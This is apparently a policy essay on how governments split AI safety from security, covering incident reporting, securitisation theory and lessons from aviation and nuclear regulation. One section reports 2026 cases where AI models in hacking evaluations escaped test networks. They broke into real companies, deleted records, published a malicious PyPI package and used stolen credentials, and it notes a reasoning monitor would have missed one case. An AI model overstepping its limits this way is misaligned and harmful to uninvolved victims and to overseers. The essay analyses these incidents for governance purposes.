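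Breaking a rule about copying code is far from escaping human control, which is much harder to test for. Hacking tests give a clear result, because an attack program either takes over the target or doesn't. Researchers have many tests for bias but disagree about which differences between groups are unfair. For loss of control, they mostly use simplified tasks in artificial settings, and a model that recognises the setting may behave better than it would elsewhere. An institute that publishes mainly on hacking may therefore be choosing the risk it can measure best, whatever its name and mandate.

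## Risks and incidents that fit neither mandate

In 2026, some tests of hacking skill led to real break-ins. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google attacked organisations that had no part in the tests. Nobody intended the attacks, so judged by intent they were a safety matter. But they also involved intrusions into other people's computers, which a cybersecurity agency normally handles. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the Meta case as a malfunction that directly led to an attempted cyberattack.

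### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four cases, the earliest from January 2026. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise built by the testing company Irregular, in which the player breaks into a machine to find a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access and didn't limit where it could search, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. For these exercises, Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards that block hacking in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

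Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

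The case that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. A document in the exercise told the fictional company's developers to install a software package that did not exist. The model published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. To get the email address it needed to register, the model at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.

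Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) called the first three cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. The models had often written in their reasoning that the internet they had reached was a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. By September, Anthropic had revised its view, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with edited evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model mention possible harm more often, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue and had been reckless about the harm.

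The incident's official cause changed in two months from a wrong network setting to a misaligned model. If a law assigned incidents to authorities by cause, this one would have moved to a different authority long after the victims needed help. It was also only a partial loss of control. The model acted against its operators' intentions, but they could have stopped it if they had been watching, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything or pursue a goal beyond the task.

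The remedies also belong to two fields. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test networks, a job for security engineers, would have prevented all four incidents. But in a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Reducing those rates requires alignment research. Some monitoring tools also failed for a reason a network engineer might not expect. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

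### Other companies and a government tester

| Tester or developer | How the model got online | What it did | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exploited an unknown software flaw | Broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Misconfiguration | Broke into several organisations | 30 July |
| UK AI Security Institute, testing Mythos 5 | The institute gave it access | Took unauthorised actions on the internet | 4 August |
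| Meta | Misconfiguration | Exploited a flaw in another company's systems | 5 August |
| Google | Same problem at Irregular | Entered three protected systems | 18 September |

OpenAI's agent found its own way out of the test environment, unlike Anthropic's and Meta's, as Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) points out. OpenAI's case is therefore better evidence of a containment problem that correct settings alone would not solve. Meta blamed Irregular's misconfiguration, according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google's model guessed a password in one case and found published credentials in two others. Google told reporters that the model stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

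The British case is a problem for proposals to put AI institutes in charge of such incidents, because an institute that runs dangerous experiments needs another body to inspect them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during the British institute's own test, after the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

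### Who found out and who was told

Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI's disclosure. On 23 July it stopped all its hacking tests and started to review 141,006 test runs. It had identified three incidents by the next day, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the incidents. The first search missed the January incident, which Anthropic found in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

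A cybersecurity agency often learns about an intrusion from the victim. Here the victims hadn't noticed the intrusions, so they couldn't report them, and the best evidence was in the developer's files. Disclosure was also slow. Google's model broke into the three systems in May, Irregular notified the AI companies in late July, and the public found out in September.

In its July account, Anthropic lists Irregular, the affected organisations and the PyPI team among those it told, but no public authority. The evaluation organisation METR is now investigating, with access to transcripts and staff, under an initial eight-week agreement with Anthropic that both can agree to extend. METR's investigation is a serious outside check, but it exists only because Anthropic consented. No American authority was required to investigate the incidents, inspect the test networks, confirm that the victims had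 repaired the damage or publish anything.

Two days after Meta's disclosure, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked the company whether it had notified any federal agency, and if so, when and with what information. No federal law required it to do so. She called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with companies on undisclosed safety measures, which lawmakers criticised as "ad-hoc".

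California has a reporting law, but it probably didn't cover these cases. Loss of control of a frontier model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A model that steals a database without injuring anyone doesn't meet that test. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

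### Europe's first enforcement case

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). OpenAI has already reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office under the EU requirement. To make reporting easier, the Commission has published a template and assured companies that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

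OpenAI sent the AI Office no formal report on two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. The other involved RubyGems, a software registry. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, and alleged that they had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest.

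OpenAI may have had no duty to report. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights law. An attempted break-in may cause none of these, and may also fall short of the serious cybersecurity breaches that the Code of Practice adds. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

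Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first such requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also convened its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss "incidents of loss of control", so it evidently did not regard them as cybersecurity cases alone.

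Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not excluded, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an accidental escape. The AI Office could answer that these companies already sell other powerful models, and that under the Act's preamble they should reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life. If that argument fails, the EU's strongest AI regulator will have no power over the stage at which developers switch safeguards off.

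### The four powers applied to a break-in

Suppose the PyPI attack happened in a country with a cybersecurity agency, an AI institute without legal powers, and a product regulator. The table shows what each could do.

| Power | Cybersecurity agency | AI institute | Product regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Receives reports from victims, who noticed nothing | Sees transcripts if the developer agrees | Can demand documents about products on sale |
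| Testing | Can check whether the test network is sealed, if invited | Can check whether the model attacks real systems | Can examine the model after its release |
| Setting rules | Can usually bind essential services, but not an AI laboratory's test network | Can propose standards | Enforces rules for products, not experiments |
| Responding | Helps victims and warns others | Explains why the model behaved as it did | Can order a recall, but has nothing to recall |

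The product regulator's checks come too late, because they begin only after a system reaches the market (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The cybersecurity agency and the institute have useful knowledge, but neither can order the developer to stop testing.

The EU's AI Office would be better placed than any of them if the research exemption doesn't apply, because it holds all four powers. But it is small. The Next Web reported in the summer that its enforcement unit had 36 people. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could help. It already supports the same Commission department, and Anthropic has offered it access to the Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

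### Stolen weights and biased decisions

The theft of a model's weights begins as an intentional attack and then becomes a safety failure. A thief who copies the weights escapes the developer's filters, monitoring and bans, and can train away the model's refusals, as anyone can with an open-weight model. A cybersecurity agency would investigate the break-in, and an institute could estimate what the stolen model can do. A product regulator could withdraw the developer's version from sale, but this wouldn't affect the thief's copy. California counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only when it results in death or bodily injury, and by then a warning is of little use.

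A biased decision involves no break-in to investigate and often no moment at which anyone could call for help. Courts and equality regulators often depend on a complaint, but a rejected job applicant rarely knows how a program scored the others. Finding a pattern of bias requires comparing many decisions, and the British and American institutes no longer have that task.

A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that the EU's draft guidance would make discrimination in recruitment or credit scoring reportable if it significantly interfered with fundamental rights on a large scale. This would assign responsibility for a harm that a security agency would probably never see. But the high-risk rules for hiring don't apply until December 2027, and a provider would have to look for bias before it could report any.

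### Cockpit doors and nuclear barriers

Older industries have had disasters at the boundary between safety and security. After hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required reinforced cockpit doors that pilots could lock from the inside. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

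The cockpit door worked as its designers intended. Cabin crew could enter an emergency code from outside if the pilots were unconscious. A person in the cockpit could block the code for several minutes at a time, in case a hijacker had forced it out of a flight attendant. The design therefore gave keeping hijackers out priority over reaching unconscious pilots. There had been a warning in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out the co-pilot and crashed the plane, killing 33 people.

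Three days after the Germanwings crash, the EU's aviation safety agency recommended that two authorised people always be in the cockpit. A year later it let airlines decide on the basis of a risk assessment. Germanwings' parent company, Lufthansa, dropped the practice in 2017, partly because swapping crew members meant opening the cockpit door more often, so the obvious safety fix had created a new security risk. French accident investigators did not propose changing the cockpit lock and concentrated on medical remedies, which were more promising and concerned pilots' mental health and the limits of medical confidentiality.

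Nuclear plants have a similar conflict. A barrier that slows a saboteur can also slow an operator or firefighter in an emergency. In its standards, the IAEA therefore asks for safety and security measures to be designed together so that neither compromises the other. Its guidance covers how separate authorities should coordinate. This approach works even where the vocabulary is confusing, as in French nuclear law.

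AI developers face a version of this problem when deciding who can access their models. Strict controls help protect weights from thieves, but they also keep out researchers who might discover that a model is misaligned.

### Which remedies suit AI

**A duty to consult** is the easiest to copy. Since 2009, American nuclear operators have had to assess whether a planned security change could harm safety, or a planned safety change could harm security, before making it. An AI equivalent would require developers to confirm that a test network is sealed before removing a model's safeguards. Anthropic has already set requirements that outside partners must meet before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A law could apply the same check to every developer and to government institutes.

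Consultation fails when secrecy prevents one side from telling the other what it knows. After the September 11 attacks, American regulators required nuclear plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosions. They briefed Japan's regulator on these security measures, but it did not pass them on to plant operators. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry later concluded that the measures might have prevented the Fukushima accident of 2011. Similarly, if a classified benchmark for hacking skills showed the NSA that a model tends to escape test networks, secrecy could keep the agency from warning the people who design them.

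A regulator responsible for both safety and security can use its power over one to deal with problems in the other. Japan created a nuclear regulator with both responsibilities after Fukushima. In 2021 it effectively barred the power company TEPCO from restarting the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, even though the reactors had passed its safety review. This would have been harder if separate agencies had handled safety and security.

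The same case exposed the limits of a merger. In one of TEPCO's failures, an employee used a colleague's identity card to enter a control room. The regulator's staff knew in September 2020 but didn't tell the commissioners until January 2021, and in the meantime the commissioners approved the plant's safety rules. An AI institute and a cybersecurity team in one building would therefore still need a rule on what each must tell the other. Sharing a building could also concentrate attention on dangers that both teams understand, which would not help with bias.

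In the first hours of an incident, when nobody knows the cause, it is best to have one agency in the lead. American aviation officials learned this from TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996. The FBI suspected a bomb or missile and ran a criminal investigation for 16 months alongside the accident investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board. The two agencies clashed over access to witnesses and evidence. The FBI found no evidence of a crime, and the safety board blamed an explosion in a fuel tank.

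Under a law Congress passed in 2000, the National Transportation Safety Board leads a crash investigation unless the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, finds signs of an intentional criminal act. The FBI then takes priority, but the board may continue its own investigation. Few crashes have tested the rule since then, so there is less evidence that it works than that its absence caused problems.

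An AI version would need a different trigger, because a model can carry out an attack that looks deliberate but that no person intended. The cybersecurity agency could lead at first, since victims need the same help whatever the cause. The AI institute could receive the transcripts immediately and investigate the model. Britain is planning its response to emergencies involving AI agents but has not yet named a lead. The lead will also need a law that requires developers to report incidents early, because in Anthropic's cases, the two victims the company reached did not know that anything had happened.

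## Does the wording decide, or do politics and expertise?

Reporting laws and rules on lead agencies take years to pass, while new wording takes little effort. If wording determined what institutions do, governments could achieve a great deal just by writing better definitions. Writers on AI policy often fail to distinguish between three claims about the effect of wording, some much stronger than others.

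### Three claims and what they predict

The boldest claim is that language shapes institutions, even if officials don't notice the effect. If so, countries where one everyday word means both safety and security should tend to give both jobs to one body, and countries with two words should tend to split them.

Hardly anyone defends the language claim in that form, but Zhao (2026) defends a milder one in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*. Zhao argues that Chinese engineers know accidents differ from attacks but have to explain the difference from context each time, because no short Chinese term marks it in paper titles, course modules, requirement templates and review checklists. Once a category is in such documents, it influences what an organisation records and overlooks. This argument gives more reason to expect risk registers that confuse accidents with attacks than to expect a particular ministry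 to get a new institute. Zhao supports it with examples and does not measure how often the confusion occurs.

A second claim is that, in any language, official framing shapes institutions. If that is true, then after ministers call AI a threat to national security, security agencies should gain powers, secrecy should increase, and subjects that don't sound like threats should lose staff.

The third explanation is that institutions choose the words that suit them. A minister decides where the work will go, or an agency decides it wants the work, and the label follows from that decision. If this is right, we would expect the work to change before the name does, and agencies with different missions to describe the same technology differently.

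### Securitisation theory

Researchers in international relations have developed the framing claim into a theory of securitisation, the process by which political actors turn an issue into a matter of security. The idea comes from Wæver's 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, which treats "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, like a promise or a bet. A state representative who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. Wæver concluded that something is a security problem when elites declare it one, and warned that people in power can use the declaration to gain control of an issue.

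Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, in *Security*, a book published in 1998, gave the audience a larger part. Their account has three steps:

1. A securitising actor, usually a political leader, presents something as a threat to the survival of a "referent object", such as the state.
2. An audience accepts this. Until it does, the actor has only made a "securitising move".
3. The actor can then take emergency measures that normal politics would not allow, such as acting in secret or breaking rules that would otherwise apply.

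None of this depends on whether the danger is real. A leader can securitise a genuine threat or an imaginary one.

By this standard, Britain's renaming of its AI institute was at most a securitising move. Kyle announced it at a security conference, but no exceptional measure followed, and the institute gained no legal power. The American order of June 2026 is a better candidate for securitisation because secrecy followed it, although its text kept participation voluntary. Later reports that officials had "rejected or pulled back" models fit the theory better than the order does.

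The American audience is also hard to identify. Congress did not vote on the order, and the public could not read the framework. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* suggests looking for the "enabling audience", the one that empowers the actor, and distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair lacked public support in Britain but won the vote in parliament. For a voluntary testing programme, the enabling audience may be the handful of companies that have to hand over their models.

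Critics have attacked this part of the theory most often. Stritzel (2007) found a central tension between the claim that the utterance itself creates the security issue, which leaves the audience with nothing to do, and the claim that the audience has to agree, which makes the utterance only one part of a longer social process. It is also unclear what counts as agreement. Some researchers treat a change of policy as the sign of agreement, but this is circular when agreement is supposed to explain the change of policy.

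McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, calls the framework too narrow because it focuses on the speech of powerful people, on the moment when they speak, and on threats rather than any positive meaning of security. The first criticism matters most for AI, because a focus on speech can leave out bureaucratic practice. American defence and intelligence agencies were planning joint AI tests with the institute in November 2024, when it still had "safety" in its name. Much of the move towards security took place in routine meetings before any president announced it.

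### The theory applied to AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organisations and news outlets. They distinguish talk of threats, which involves an adversary, urgency and exceptional measures, from talk of risks, which involves precautions and continuous management. They labelled passages by subject and compared how often each label occurred:

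| Share of all labels in the document | National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | Biden's executive order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Militarisation | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission's text also referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the contrast mainly to the bodies' different mandates, which would support the claim that institutions choose their words. But the two documents are four years apart and come from different presidencies, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a mandate from that of a change of government. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tested the effect of a change of government on other texts and found the evidence inconclusive, because one of Trump's first-term orders also sounded more like risk management.

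Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the EU, the United States and China. A program moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which words appeared together. The strength of the link between words a and b is

NPMI(a, b) = ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))] / −ln p(a, b),

where p(a) is the share of windows that contain a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both. The result is 0 if the words meet only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if neither appears without the other. The closest partner of "safety" was "health" in the EU (0.517) and "robustness" in the United States (0.383). In China, the closest partner of *anquan* was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things: a product that needs a certificate, an engineering system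 that needs to work reliably, and an infrastructure that must not disturb social order.

The European result is based on much more text than the American one, since "health" appeared in 975 windows and "robustness" in only 15. The windows overlap, so a single use of a word is counted in 15 of them, and the American result probably comes from one sentence. The American texts also include Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked. The study is therefore weak evidence about the United States, though its broader conclusion may still be right, because European product law and Chinese content control exist regardless of the word counts.

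Guo and Zhang combine two of the three claims. They argue that leaders in all three places declare AI a threat, and that existing bureaucracies then turn the threat into work they already know how to do. They acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

### Explanations that don't depend on words

Existing expertise explains many of the choices. Japan's institute, which tested attack code, was housed in the agency that receives reports of software flaws, and Italy had a cybersecurity agency that could recruit engineers. But most governments had several expert bodies to choose from, so expertise narrowed the options without settling the choice. Germany put its network regulator in charge even though its cybersecurity office knew as much about attacks as Italy's did.

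Access to secrets shortens the list and helps explain the NSA's role, but it doesn't explain why the June order left out biological weapons, about which the American government also has secret knowledge.

Both 2025 renamings followed a change of government. Labour took office in Britain seven months before Kyle's announcement, and Trump returned to the White House less than five months before Lutnick's. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reported that both governments had also refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Later events fit this pattern less well. Burnham became prime minister in 2026 and kept the institute's name, while Trump went from removing AI rules to arranging tests of unreleased models without a change of president.

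Companies have their own reasons to talk about security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what they told the American government when it asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. Amazon wrote that economic and national security interests were best served by "policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". According to the paper, once policymakers equate American leadership in AI with national security, companies have a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Lobbying could explain why the June order is voluntary and bans licensing under its main section. It is a poor explanation for an intelligence agency slowing down the companies' best products. The companies took that risk when they asked officials to treat AI as a security matter.

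Sudden advances in capability explain timing better than anything else on this list. The order came less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and Britain's October measures followed a summer of escaped AI agents. However, every government faced roughly the same models in 2026. Washington turned to the NSA, London planned changes to a cybersecurity bill, Brussels sent formal requests under a product law, and Tokyo published a benchmark result. The advances can explain why they all acted, but the differences between their responses must have earlier causes.

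### Four comparisons

| Comparison | Cases | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language, different owners | English: the Cabinet Office in Britain, NIST and the NSA in the United States, a university in Singapore | Language alone does not select the owner | That vocabulary has no effect on forms and checklists |
| Different languages, similar owners | Japan, South Korea and the United States: institutes inside technical agencies | Different vocabularies can go with the same type of host | Why the hosts are similar |
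| New name, continued work | Britain in 2025, the United States in autumn 2026 | Most work can survive a new label | Whether the word or the minister's instructions removed bias from Britain's list |
| Same name, moved authority | The United States in June 2026 | A president can move power without renaming anything | That framing played no part |

The language claim has the least support. The French and Canadian institutes share the word *sécurité* but have very different hosts, which makes them an especially clean comparison. In the EU, the wording differs but the institutions don't. The AI Act assigns banks' AI to financial supervisors by default, both in French, which has two words for safety and security, and in German, which has one. Zhao's milder version of the claim could still be true, because none of these comparisons covers how engineers fill in a form.

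It is much harder to tell whether the wording decides which institutions take charge or the institutions choose the wording, since either would put security agencies and security language in the same place. In Britain, the order of events helps. The institute was already testing for weapons and cyberattacks when it had "safety" in its name. Say reports in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that its chair maintained that security had been the focus from the start. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, Kyle said that national security would "continue to be a driving principle". For most of the work, then, the security label came after the activity. Officials have an interest in describing any change as continuity, but the 2023 plans support them here.

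Bias is the exception. Kyle explained the new name and ruled out work on bias in the same letter, so the effect of the name alone can't be observed. A supporter of the framing claim can reasonably say that the word "security" made it easier to drop a subject that involves no attacker. A sceptic can reply that a government eager for growth would have dropped it under any name. The American institute lost bias too without gaining "security" in its name, which favours the sceptic, although its new mandate did stress security.

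The American order doesn't settle the matter either. The institute's name stayed the same while the NSA gained authority, but the order's title contains "Security". Its drafters may have chosen the NSA because they saw a security problem, or they may have chosen the agency first and worded the order to match. Early drafts and records of meetings between the agencies could show which came first.

Adding countries would help only a little. If each of the five rival explanations can be present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the ten members of the international network plus China could fill at most 11. The cases also aren't independent, because governments set up their institutes within about 15 months of one another and learned from Britain's example. Similar institutions may therefore be copies rather than separate responses to the same cause.

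In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) met the same difficulty with six governance arrangements, including the British institute and companies' voluntary commitments. Rost rated each on six qualities, such as accountability and resilience, and found more strain where the AI was more capable. But some of the most capable systems also had the weakest institutions, for reasons that may have nothing to do with capability. Rost therefore offers the pattern as a hypothesis for others to test.

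The comparisons best support a modest version of the choice claim, that governments mostly fit AI into institutions they already have and pick words that suit the result. Framing may still matter at the edge of an institution's mandate, where a subject such as bias has few defenders or loss of control needs a new justification.

### Keeping the concepts separate

Governments have to choose a policy before the causal question is settled. The case for separate terms is that people can only check a duty if they know which duty it is. Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose maker argues that it has a safeguard for every hazard it identified. An attacker gets past the signature check on a wireless software update and changes the threshold at which the car's sensors react. The attack is a security problem, but it defeats the safety argument. Reviewers told only of an "anquan problem"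 may ask whether the list of hazards is complete without asking for a model of likely attackers or proof that the signature check works.

Zhao proposes using *anbao* for security in new papers and textbooks, but leaving the titles of laws and standards unchanged. English-speaking specialists want something similar. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks a standard taxonomy ninth among its ten most cost-effective priorities. Blurred terms can also hide the neglect of a subject. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama 2 model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, none of them in a discussion of AI security.

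The best objection is that definitions can sort a case only after someone has established the facts, and Anthropic took about two months to do that after its models' break-ins. Zhao replies that clear terms are more necessary when problems overlap. That is true for the investigators' report, but it doesn't help decide which agency should send staff on the first day.

### Managing both together

Engineers who favour managing safety and security jointly have a slogan, "if it is not secure, it is not safe". Safety features can also make a system less secure. Zhao mentions remote diagnostic connections and emergency maintenance passwords, which help technicians in a crisis but can be used by attackers at any time. Two agencies that examine the same machine separately may each approve it without noticing that one agency's requirement creates a danger the other is meant to prevent.

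Joint management does not require a single team. Zhao describes a framework by Johnson and Kelly in which safety and security specialists keep their own methods and exchange information at planned points. Safety specialists, who estimate failure rates, therefore do not have to work like security specialists, who think about opponents.

But a shared organisation has one budget and one leadership, and the concern its leaders understand best can crowd out the other. Qi and colleagues warn that conflating safety and security may leave either one "on the back burner". China's internet regulator has a mandate broad enough to cover nearly every AI risk, but the test it requires before launch deals mostly with content. Planned exchanges between separate teams reduce this danger, but they work only if someone can make a reluctant team share what it knows.

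### Using the security frame

Politicians who would ignore a paper on misaligned AI may listen to a warning about national security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer ordinary regulation, but they give a good account of the benefits of treating AI risk as a security matter. A government can use its own security agencies more easily than it can start an international negotiation, and its measures may also protect others. Countries first gave up biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security and negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards. If the US government made companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, it would also keep the weights from terrorists. Having "security" in their name may also help testers get access to models, because companies and allied agencies are used to sharing secrets with security bodies.

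But every other government can use the same argument. Britain's institute had "security" in its name and close links to defence, and it still had to wait for new American models in September 2026, reportedly at the White House's request. Rivalry can do more damage than this delay. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that governments that see AI as a source of military advantage may take less care to develop it faster. In the extreme case, one government might attack another's data centres to stop it from getting too far ahead.

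### Resisting the security frame

Opponents of the security frame say it directs attention to harms with a culprit and away from other problems, such as biased hiring programs and some weaknesses that security engineers used to study. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says discussion has moved towards protecting leading laboratories from hostile states. The writer fears that this neglects weaknesses in the models themselves, such as their dependence on huge amounts of training data and their tendency to become less reliable over time. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further and connects the new framing with weaker thresholds for acceptable risk, which would make the country less secure.

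Secrecy adds to the problem, since outsiders can't correct a bad test they aren't allowed to see. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also think much useful regulation doesn't require an emergency. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and drug companies and aircraft makers have accepted comparable duties for decades.

That example is weaker than it looks because Congress had passed no ordinary law that Biden could use to impose the reporting duty. He relied instead on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Congress still had not passed an ordinary law of this kind by early December 2026, so an American official who refuses to use security powers may have no binding power over a frontier developer before a release.
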